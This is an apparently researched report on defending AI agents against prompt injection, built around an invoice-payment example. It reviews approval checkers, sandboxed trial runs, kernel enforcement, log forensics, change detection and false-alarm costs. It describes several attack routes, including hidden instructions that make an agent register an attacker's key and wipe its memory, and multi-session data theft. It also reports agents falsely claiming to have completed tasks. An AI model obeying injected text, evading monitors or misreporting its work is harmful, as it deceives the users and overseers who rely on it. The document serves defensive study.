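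The team then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same recorded actions, misses fell to between 8% and 26%, and wrong blocks also became rarer. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would do less well, but writing down the limits takes very little effort.

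The study also measured how hiding tool outputs from a checker affects its miss rate. Across ten model settings, showing the outputs did not help when the rules were unstated, but it cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were explicit. The effect was largest for jobs that the agent cancelled by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because the number alone doesn't show who owns the job. A payment to an account number poses the same difficulty. The outputs in this test contained no injected text, so the study did not measure how much protection hiding them gives.

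The extra information Anthropic gave the checker after Apollo Research's tests makes up for part of the loss. Anthropic's software looks up this information itself, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, and a stranger who writes a web page cannot easily change it. The invoice company could do the same by giving its checker the supplier's registered account number instead of the invoice.

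### The comparison of real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual approval in actual use. The comparison used sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and a model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

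The direction of the result is plausible, and a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers found a difference in the same direction. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. All the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic, which sells the product, chose the sessions and the grading method.

The flagging is a more serious problem. Suppose that 10,000 sessions of each kind include 10 with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions will contain serious harm, although both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind there were or how many it flagged. The comparison also counts unintended harm from any cause, so it is weak evidence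 about prompt injection.

### Trying a command before approving it

A checker that examines only the text of a command may fail to predict what the command will do. For example, programmers often run a standard command to clear temporary files and rebuild a project. Instructions stored in the project determine which files the command deletes, so in some projects it may delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files it changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores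 the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. The approving model blocked 62% of the harmless tasks without the report and 1% with it. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The median wait was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

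Caper also did far better than auto mode's own checker, with which 63% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. But Wu and colleagues ran that checker with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the figure does not measure the product customers use.

The experiment also provides some evidence about timing. A rival system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent decide whether to undo them. With YoloFS, 35% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because Caper has a separate model judge the changes, whereas YoloFS relies on the agent that made them.

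A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the saved environment. The invoice agent cannot try out a real bank transfer and then undo it. A malicious program might also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it is over. Neither of the study's benchmarks tested this.

### Enforcement in the operating system

A check can also run below the agent's software, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Whatever tool an agent uses, it has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. A firewall or proxy can similarly limit which websites the agent reaches. Rewording an injection does not change the file the agent has to open or the address it has to contact.

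Argus, a system for Linux presented in November 2026 by Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, works in four steps:

1. It records the task that the user typed. A language model lists the files and websites the task names and what the agent may do with each. Argus discards any entry that the user's exact words do not support, so text from a web page cannot grant permissions.
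2. It holds network transmissions, changes to files outside the working folder and the agent's cache directories, deletions of files that existed before the session, and attempts to stop other programs. File reads and changes inside the working folder go ahead, and Argus judges them afterwards if necessary.
3. It compares each held operation with the list of permissions. If the list does not settle the matter, a second language model decides. An operation that nothing authorises does not run.
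4. It ends only the process that attempted a forbidden operation. The agent receives an error and can try another way, up to a limit of ten blocks per session.

Argus also tracks sensitive data. If a program reads a password file and passes the contents to another program, Argus marks both. The second model must then approve any transfer from a marked program to a website, even a generally approved one. This addresses thefts in which each step looks permissible on its own.

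The team built its own benchmark, ORBIT, in which agents run real commands. An attack counts as a success if it works in at least one of five runs.

| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 44% | 0 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 28% | 2 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57% | 37% | 12 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 0% | 0 of 43 |

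These figures cover 111 attacks and exclude 15 others that tried to switch off the monitoring, none of which disabled Argus. Kashyap and colleagues report 39% for GPT-5.1 with Argus because they included the 15 in that figure but not in the others. The share of tasks the agents completed fell by less than two percentage points with every model.

Argus was strongest against attacks that need unusual operations. With GPT-5.1, it stopped all 15 attempts to run an attacker's commands, but 12 of 15 attacks planted in search results still succeeded because they used the same web requests as legitimate tasks. Another 14 successful attacks came from malicious instructions in the user's own request, which Argus trusts by design. Only six attacks were designed to probe Argus's permission rules, and three of them worked on GPT-5.1 both with and without Argus.

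Kashyap and colleagues report only part of Argus's effect on the time budget. Argus takes 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, once per session, but they do not report how long a held operation waits for the second model, which is the delay a user would notice.

Argus would help an invoice agent less than a coding agent. It checks where data goes, and a payment to a thief goes to the same company-approved payment service as a payment to a supplier.

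### The case for fixed limits

All these checkers miss some attacks, so critics conclude that safety should rest on limits that hold even when the model is completely deceived. David C made this argument for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent it by keeping data and commands strictly apart, which is not possible inside a language model.

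David C therefore recommends restricting what the system can do with safeguards that do not use a language model. He cites a simple rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads strangers' emails would then have no more access than a stranger. He suggests that the task may be unsuitable for a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

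The programmer Simon Willison reached a similar view after Anthropic reported that no attack in the Trajectory Labs evaluation had succeeded against auto mode. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions recommend an ordinary-looking set-up tool that steals data. (A trial run like Caper's might reveal the theft, if the tool attempted it immediately.) He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

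CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text out of planning. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies fixed rules before every tool call. An injected sentence can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it.

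An untrusted document can still supply false data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change an agent's task from attacks that keep the task but falsify its details, such as an account number. CaMeL can block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document, but this could also block legitimate payments, because honest suppliers put their account numbers on invoices too.

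### What each approach costs

Defenders of checkers reply that an agent is useful largely because it can read strangers' text and act on it. They can also point out that people remove strict limits that get in their way, and a limit gives no protection once it is removed. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic.

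In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this dispute on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They offered each defence thousands of tool calls that the tasks did not need and recorded which ones it would allow. A harmless read counted as 1, and an irreversible action affecting money or another person counted as 27. The second column below gives the weighted share of unnecessary calls that each defence allowed, and the third counts the attacks that would have succeeded if the agent had obeyed them.

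| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 87% | 65% |
| Progent | 10% | 34 of 609 | 88% | 88% |
| AC4A | 11% | 46 of 609 | 86% | 51% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 92% | 89% |

Auto mode added little overhead but let far more attacks through, although it was designed for coding rather than for the banking, travel and office tasks in this test. Sharma and colleagues could score it only on calls that its own agent agreed to propose, so its figures come from a smaller set of calls.

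CaMeL's loss of 22 percentage points is close to the result of the Argus study, in which GPT-5.1 completed 98% of tasks without a defence and 77% with CaMeL. These two results do not support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL's task performance is "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent. However, Sharma and colleagues found a loss of only 4 points with a smaller model.

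Progent has a language model write a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task, and it revises the list as results arrive. It let through almost as few attacks as CaMeL without reducing the number of tasks completed. Strict limits need not make an agent much less useful if they fit the task closely. With a weaker model writing the list, though, task completion fell by 5 points and 13% of attacks got through.

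OpenAI's Codex combines the two approaches. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed limits on files and network access. When it asks to cross one of those limits, a separate agent approves or denies the request in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) warns that this is not a guarantee and that the reviewer examines only requests to cross those limits.

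The reviewer can also approve an action that it has correctly rated as poorly authorised. In one run by Yang and colleagues, it gave 30 medium-risk actions that rating and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. An operator who wants authorisation to be a strict requirement should enforce it in ordinary code.

The invoice company could do this for payments. Its payment service would accept only accounts in the supplier register, which the agent cannot edit, and only amounts up to the value of the order. If 1% of the 2,000 daily payments involved a new or changed account, staff would have to phone 20 suppliers a day. The rule would stop a false account number on an otherwise normal invoice, which none of the detectors could recognise. It would not help with the agent's emails, because a reply to a supplier may contain almost anything. A model would still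 have to check each email before it is sent.

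## Finding attacks in logs and trends

If the check on outgoing emails misses an attack, the invoice company may notice only weeks later, for example when a supplier complains that a competitor has seen its prices. Unless the company kept the right logs, investigators can't find out which text made the agent send the price list or which other sessions read that text. Analysts can also use logs to find attacks that nobody has complained about, because some patterns appear only across many sessions.

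### What to record

*Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes what operators of agents should log. The table adapts the guide's main items to the invoice company.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each text the agent read, with its source and time | Which email, web page or file contained the instruction |
| Each tool call, with its parameters and result | Which file the agent attached, and to which address it sent it |
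| The identity and permissions the agent used, and any human approval | Whether the agent had access it did not need |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and monitors | Whether a recent change opened the way |
| Session identifiers, and links between sessions | Which other users or agents the same text reached |
| Changes to the agent's stored memory | Whether a text from an earlier session caused the action |
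| The agent's stated reasoning, if the supplier provides it | Which text the agent connected with each step |

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that metadata alone, such as times and sizes, is not enough to detect attacks, although storing only metadata would take less space. Its detector also uses the contents of tool calls and responses. It classifies a session only after the last call, which is fine for an audit but too late to block any of the session's calls.

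An attacker who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. OWASP therefore recommends storing logs where the agent cannot modify them. The logging software can also sign the input, output and model version together in each entry and add a timestamp from an independent service. Investigators can then tell whether someone has altered or backdated an entry.

### Reconstructing an attack

Searching for a specific value is often a good start. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes an audit that takes a value such as a destination account, checks whether it appears in the user's own request, and lists the earlier outside documents that contain it. If the account number appears only in one supplier's attachment, investigators can examine that attachment next. The match does not prove that the attachment caused the payment, and the audit separates findings backed by the records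 from mere assertions.

This search does not work for actions without a distinctive value. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to copy a software release from a website to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the website makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its memory, while it carries on with the user's task. If an auditor notices only the cleared memory, the key may stay in place and the attacker can return.

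AgentTracer, the system that Yao and colleagues built, starts from the suspicious action and works backwards:

1. It finds the user request that preceded the action and takes the part of the log between the two.
2. A language model uses the agent's stated reasoning to work out which earlier text led to each tool call.
3. The system compares each call with what the user's request authorises.
4. It follows the unauthorised calls back to their origin. If that is an outside text, AgentTracer reports an injection and lists the steps that followed from it.

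Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with five months of ordinary logs containing 9,000 tool calls. In 94% of 600 tests, AgentTracer found the exact log entry where the injected text had come in. On a separate sample of 100 attacks, its success rate was again 94%, compared with 70% for OpenAI's Codex reading the raw logs.

When the team linked calls by their order in time instead of by the agent's reasoning, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious steps recovered fell from 90% to 59%. A company whose supplier does not disclose the model's reasoning will probably get results closer to the lower figures. OWASP warns that even when the reasoning is available, it is text the model produced and may not match the computation behind it.

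Each of these tests began with an action that the researchers had already marked as suspicious. AgentTracer can therefore shorten an investigation, but a person or another system has to start it. The researchers did not measure how often AgentTracer attributes actions with other causes to an injection, though they found that it misclassified 3.5% of legitimate steps as unauthorised.

### Patterns across sessions

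Text planted on a supplier's website may reach the invoice agent in hundreds of sessions. If a detector scores the text just below its threshold, no single session will look alarming. But an analyst who groups the logs by text can see that the same unusual passage preceded a blocked payment in 12 sessions. Once the company confirms one attack, the same search lists everyone the text has reached.

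Attackers can avoid an exact match by rewording the text for each target. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends variants of one injection to a coding agent, a customer-support agent and a data-analysis agent, each run by a different team. Each team sees one minor incident, but a gateway that handles all three agents' traffic could compare the variants.

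Park and colleagues score how similar each pair of sessions is, giving 60% of the weight to the sequence of tool calls and 40% to writing style. They also measured timing but gave it no weight because it did not help on their benchmark. A pair from the same campaign scored higher than an unrelated pair 82% of the time. Ordinary detectors did little better than chance at this, as expected of tools built to judge single sessions.

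An 82% chance of ranking two pairs correctly is still far too low for a usable alarm, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sessions. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of ten sessions accounts for only 45 of them. If the method wrongly linked just 1% of unrelated pairs, analysts would have about 5,000 false links to check. Comparing only sessions that another monitor has already flagged makes more sense, and Park and colleagues intend their method to be used as this kind of second stage. They did not test it against an attacker who could see the similarity scores and adapt to them.

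Repeated probing leaves a different pattern, a series of nearly identical inputs as the attacker adjusts the wording. OWASP suggests grouping similar inputs over a long period, since an attacker may mix them with unrelated requests. Limiting the request rate gives the company more time to notice the attack. At one attempt a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes about a week. But an attacker may spread the attempts over many accounts, or rehearse on a similar model elsewhere and send the company only the version that works.

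The order of actions can be suspicious even if each action is normal. The invoice agent often reads supplier websites, opens price lists and sends emails. The first session in which it does all three in that order is worth reviewing. Legitimate new tasks also produce new sequences, so a new sequence alone doesn't prove an attack.

The steps may also be spread over several sessions. In an example from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), an agent reads a password in one session, summarises it as ordinary text in a weekly digest in another, and sends it out as an attachment to a status update in a third. By then, nothing marks the text as confidential. An investigator could trace it if the logs linked the sessions and recorded where each stored text came from.

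Filtering a log before giving it to a language model may help the model find such attacks. Azarafrooz tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios, the second of which included attacks that were invisible within any single session. The share of attacks detected was about half as large on the second set as on the first, both for a judge that examined one session at a time and for a model that read the full log. The logs fitted easily into the model's input, so length limits did not cause the drop. A system that passed only the 50 most suspicious fragments to the same model did best on both sets. The sets are small, and Azarafrooz used only Anthropic's models and first-draft prompts, so the result justifies trying such a filter but does not establish how much it helps.

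Azarafrooz also points out that, in the full-log approach, fragments that are harmless in separate sessions can form a prompt injection when the software joins them, and the model that reads the log may then obey it. That model should therefore be unable to do much harm. For example, it should not be able to delete logs or change permissions.

Azarafrooz objects to log analysis more generally because an attack has already happened by the time someone searches the log. Azarafrooz also argues from information theory that a log of later events cannot contain more information about the attacker's goal than the prompt that caused them. This is true of a log that records only events such as file changes and network connections, but it is much less of a problem if the log also contains every text the agent read. In an indirect injection, the user's prompt is harmless and the attacker's goal appears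 in the tool output.

### Detecting a change in a rate

A company can also watch for attacks without comparing texts, by counting how often its monitors raise a flag. Suppose the invoice company's detector normally flags 1% of items, almost all of them harmless, and an attack campaign raises this to 2%. A daily count would reveal the change, but possibly not until the end of the day. Counting every minute would be faster but very noisy, since the agent reads only about 70 items a minute and the detector normally flags zero, one or two of them.

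The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of item t).

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability after the change to its probability before. For the invoice company, a flagged item adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 to the score, and an unflagged item adds ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102. At the normal rate of 1%, the score falls on average and keeps returning to zero. At 2%, it rises on average, and the company raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold b.

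The score never falls below zero, so a quiet month cannot build up a negative total that a later campaign would have to offset before being detected. The score also carries over from item to item, so it can detect small changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with random noise whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, while its standard deviation stays at 1. The change is invisible in a plot of the data, but with a threshold of 2 the test detects it 60 observations after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112.

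### How long detection takes

In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out how good this tradeoff can get. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory that judges a test by its worst-case delay. If γ is the mean number of items between false alarms, the smallest possible mean delay is approximately

ln(γ) / D,

and Page's test achieves it when γ is very large. According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), later papers from 1986 and 1990 showed that the test is optimal by Lorden's standard.

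D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per item after the change. For a flag rate that moves from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

D is zero if the two rates are equal and increases as they move apart. In Itkin's (2026) explanation of the formula in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, each item after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the test must collect ln(γ) units before it can stop.

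For a rise from 1% to 2%, D is about 0.0039. If the invoice company accepts one false alarm per 10 million items, or one every 100 days, ln(γ) is 16.1. The delay is then about 4,100 items, which the agent reads in an hour. The table gives the delay for other rates, using a test designed for each rate.

| Flag rate during the campaign | D | Delay in items | Delay in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.00005 | 330,000 | 3.3 days |
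| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 15,000 | 3.5 hours |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 4,100 | 1 hour |
| 5% | 0.041 | 390 | 6 minutes |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Going from one false alarm in 100 days to one in 1,000 days would add about 590 items to the delay at 2%, or eight to nine minutes.

The formula also gives a higher threshold than the invoice company needs. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states that the time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b, but the constant of proportionality can be large. By a more exact calculation, a threshold of 16.1 would give the company a false alarm only about once in 120 years. Lowering the threshold to about 10 gives the intended rate of one false alarm in 100 days and cuts the delay to about 2,400 items, or 35 minutes.

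All these figures assume that items are independent and that the normal rate stays at 1%. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends tests of this kind for deployed language models but warns that their interactions depend on one another and that normal behaviour changes over time. Either problem could cause false alarms at the invoice company. Twenty-four flagged items in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 16.1, so one supplier who uploads 30 old invoices in a format the detector tends to flag could set off the alarm. If an update to a tool's output format raises the normal rate above 1.44%, the score will rise on average even without an attack, and the alarm will keep going off until the company resets the baseline.

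Real detectors can be much slower than Lorden's limit. Itkin applied the theory to hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was a delay of about 1.3 tokens from the start of a hallucination. The best detectors missed more than two-thirds of hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the rest. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. The invoice company can measure its normal flag rate directly, but it has to guess how far a campaign will raise that rate.

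### Campaigns and single attacks

The test cannot find a single targeted injection. If the detector flags one malicious invoice, the score rises by 0.693, and the next 68 unflagged items cancel the rise in about a minute. If the detector misses the invoice, the score falls slightly, as it would for any harmless item.

Even a doubling of attacks may be too small to notice. The company normally receives 10 malicious items a day, and its detector flags 8 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. If the number of malicious items doubles to 20, the daily total rises from about 1,008 flags to 1,016. Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 17 months before the test detects this change. The formula is not accurate for such a small change, since the test would raise several false alarms in that time, but with that many false alarms the company would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

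A rise to 2%, by contrast, requires nearly 1,300 malicious items a day if the detector catches 80% of them. In a campaign that large, the agent would read about 50 malicious items in the hour before the alarm. The company could look for smaller campaigns by running separate tests on rarer events, such as blocked payments or denied requests for access, where a few extra cases stand out more, but each test would add its own false alarms.

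To detect a single attack, the company needs to look for events that almost never happen in normal work. OWASP mentions decoys, such as a file that no legitimate task would require. If the company creates a decoy file called "supplier passwords" and an agent opens it even once, that is strong evidence of an attack, and no trend is needed. But a decoy only detects attackers who look for that kind of file.

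### Agents that wrongly report success

Instead of counting flags, a company might ask a language model to judge each completed run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such judges on agents that falsely claim to have completed a task, such as an airline's agent confirming a refund that does not exist in the database. These failures occurred without anyone trying to hijack the agents.

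Advani used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those. Advani trained a small classifier on word patterns in the runs and compared it with five language models as judges. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier scored highest, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with only 13% using the best judge's scores. Half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, and the judge took four seconds.

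The classifier does outperform the judge, and its advantage in precision is larger than the published comparison suggests. Advani reports that 58% of the judge's flags were correct, slightly more than the classifier's. But the published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. With the same error rates on the classifier's sample, the judge would find about 16% of the false successes, and only about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

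The judges failed mainly because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. Giving them the full task specification did not help. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, Advani used only the sequence of calls to the agents' apps, without any of the language. The judges did no better, but the classifier did well. Agents that wrongly claimed success had typically looked up a lot of information without changing anything. This is some evidence that the order of actions in a log can reveal failures that an agent reports as successes.

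This does not show that the classifier would catch a hijacked agent. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of verdicts changed for both the classifier and the judges, and a real attacker could try many more variations. The classifier also did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. To check whether a payment went to the right supplier, a company should compare the agent's report with the bank's record.

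### Fragmented logs, missing ground truth and privacy

All of these methods need complete logs, which are hard to collect. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring deployed AI systems. The invoice company's records of one payment may be split among the model's supplier, the email provider, the bank and its own servers. Unless every system records the same identifier for the request, investigators have to match the entries by time, and the systems' clocks may differ. Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned employees who use AI tools through personal accounts, which may leave nothing in the company's logs.

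Ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which items were attacks, is often late, expensive or unavailable. If the detector misses an injection and the agent ignores it, nobody reports or counts it, so the company can't calculate its real miss rate from the logs alone. Planted test injections measure only how the monitors perform on the company's own tests. Missing ground truth also affects the baseline for a trend test. If an attack campaign was already under way when the company measured its normal flag rate, the test will treat that campaign as normal.

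Privacy limits what a company can keep and share. The invoice agent's logs contain bank details and private emails, so anyone who stole them might not need to attack the agent. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help others identify its user. The law or promises to customers may also prevent companies from sharing logs, even when the same attacker has targeted several companies.

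OWASP suggests that operators store some parameters only as summaries or hashes. A hash is a code computed from a text, and identical texts produce identical hashes. The company could use hashes to find the same account number in 300 sessions without storing the number. It would need to add a secret key to the calculation, or a thief could compute the hash of every possible account number and look for matches. But differently worded versions of the same injection have unrelated hashes, and Park and colleagues' method needs the original text to compare writing styles.

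Deleting logs early also protects privacy, but some attacks take a long time to have an effect. An instruction that an agent reads in an email and stores in its memory may influence a payment months later. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators will find the payment but not the email that caused it.

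## False alarms, costs and the choice of threshold

Every monitor described so far raises some false alarms. When attacks are rare, even a good monitor's alarms are mostly false, and handling them can cost more than the attacks would have.

### Why most alarms are false

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. His example was a small site that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 0.002% of the records belonged to an intrusion. Even if the software flagged all of those and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, 98% of its alarms would be false.

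People tend to overlook base rates. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The invoice agent reads 100,000 items a day, of which 10 are malicious, so π is 0.0001. Suppose the company installs the best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test, which caught 82.2% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Each day it would raise about 8 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 0.8%. If staff spend ten minutes on each alarm, they need about 167 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people and about 20 hours for each attack they find.

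Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because precision would rise only to 1% even if the detector caught every attack. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to πd/(1 − π), or about 0.008%, which is one false alarm per 12,000 harmless items.

Few published tests are large enough to confirm such a low rate. At its default threshold, the same detector flagged none of Liu's 339 clean AgentDojo outputs. The 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is 0.9%, which would mean nearly 900 false alarms a day at the invoice company. To show that the rate is below 0.008%, the company would need about 36,500 harmless outputs without a single false alarm. Its agent reads that many in nine hours, but someone would have to check that they were all harmless.

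Few false-positive rates from production have been published, and the lowest are for a different task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for harmful requests would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, compared with 0.38% for the version Anthropic described in early 2025. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate is lower. An injection detector that flagged 0.05% of harmless items would give the invoice company 50 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, but it would have to flag them at a sixth of that rate for half the alarms to be real.

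### Errors over a long task

A low error rate per action can become a high one per task. If a monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in n actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Anthropic reported that auto mode's checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Reducing that chance to 5% would require the checker to wrongly block only 0.05% of harmless actions.

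Liu's results can be used to test the assumption of independence because they include false alarms both per output and per task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of clean AgentDojo outputs. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts that the detector would stop 71% of tasks, and it stopped 69%. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of outputs, so the formula predicts 74%, but the detector stopped only 54%.

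The gap probably arises because false alarms cluster in certain tasks. Differences in task length also contribute. The formula therefore tends to overestimate how many tasks a monitor will interrupt. Clustering also has a drawback. At the invoice company, it could mean that the detector stops few invoices from most suppliers but nearly every invoice from one whose documents have an unusual format.

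### When an alarm is worth raising

Axelsson's argument shows how many alarms will be false, but not how many false alarms are acceptable. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) argues that a required false-alarm level is an incomplete measure of a detector because it leaves out the cost of mistakes. For example, a detector with 1% precision would be excellent if each true alarm prevented a million-dollar theft.

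A simple rule takes costs into account. If p is the probability that an item is an attack, L the loss that an alarm would avert, and c the cost of a false alarm, the monitor should flag the item when

p × L > c.

The threshold for p is then c/L if a true alarm costs as much to handle as a false one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold from the costs of all four combinations of decision and outcome. If only mistakes have a cost, the threshold is c/(c + L), which is close to c/L when L is much larger than c.

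Elkan illustrates the calculation with credit cards. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above 2%, so it should refuse some large purchases that are almost certainly legitimate.

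The invoice company's thresholds differ even more. Suppose staff time costs $60 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $10. If the agent is about to make an irreversible payment of $5,000, a review is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 10/5,000, or 0.2%. If it is about to change a draft that staff could restore for $50, the threshold is 20%.

A single threshold for both kinds of action wastes money. Suppose that the agent proposes 50 such payments and 50 such edits in a day, each with a 1% probability of being an attack, and that reviewers recognise every attack they look at.

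| Threshold | Cost of reviews | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for everything | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 20% for everything | $0 | $2,525 | $2,525 |
| 0.2% for payments, 20% for edits | $500 | $25 | $525 |

The strict threshold makes staff spend $500 on edits to prevent an expected loss of $25. The lenient one leaves every payment unchecked.

The monitor's position also matters. If it checks emails before the agent reads them, and the agent obeys only 2% of the injections it reads, stopping a malicious email averts an average loss of $100 (2% of $5,000). A $10 review is then worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 10%, but for the detector's average alarm that probability is only 0.8%. If the software instead attached a warning to the email automatically, at a cost of one cent, the threshold would be 0.02% even if the warning stopped only half of the attacks,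 and the same alarms would be well worth raising.

Experiments with robots support the point about low-cost responses. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors that watch AI-controlled robots and raise an alarm when a task seems about to fail. No monitor was shown to cost less than never intervening when the robots rarely failed. When researchers weakened the robots' control models to make failures more common, one type of monitor cost less in three of six tests. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this did not make any of them clearly worthwhile for the robots that rarely failed. The monitors still passed 61 of 75 comparisons on common measures of detection and timing, so a buyer who looked only at those measures could have chosen monitors that cost more than they saved.

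Ulvila and Gaffney calculated when operators should act on a detector's alarms. They assumed that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For one detector, the cheapest policy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million was an attack, and to treat *every* session as an attack if more than 0.7% were. Between these limits, the operator should respond to the alarms but adjust the detector's setting to the proportion of sessions that are attacks.

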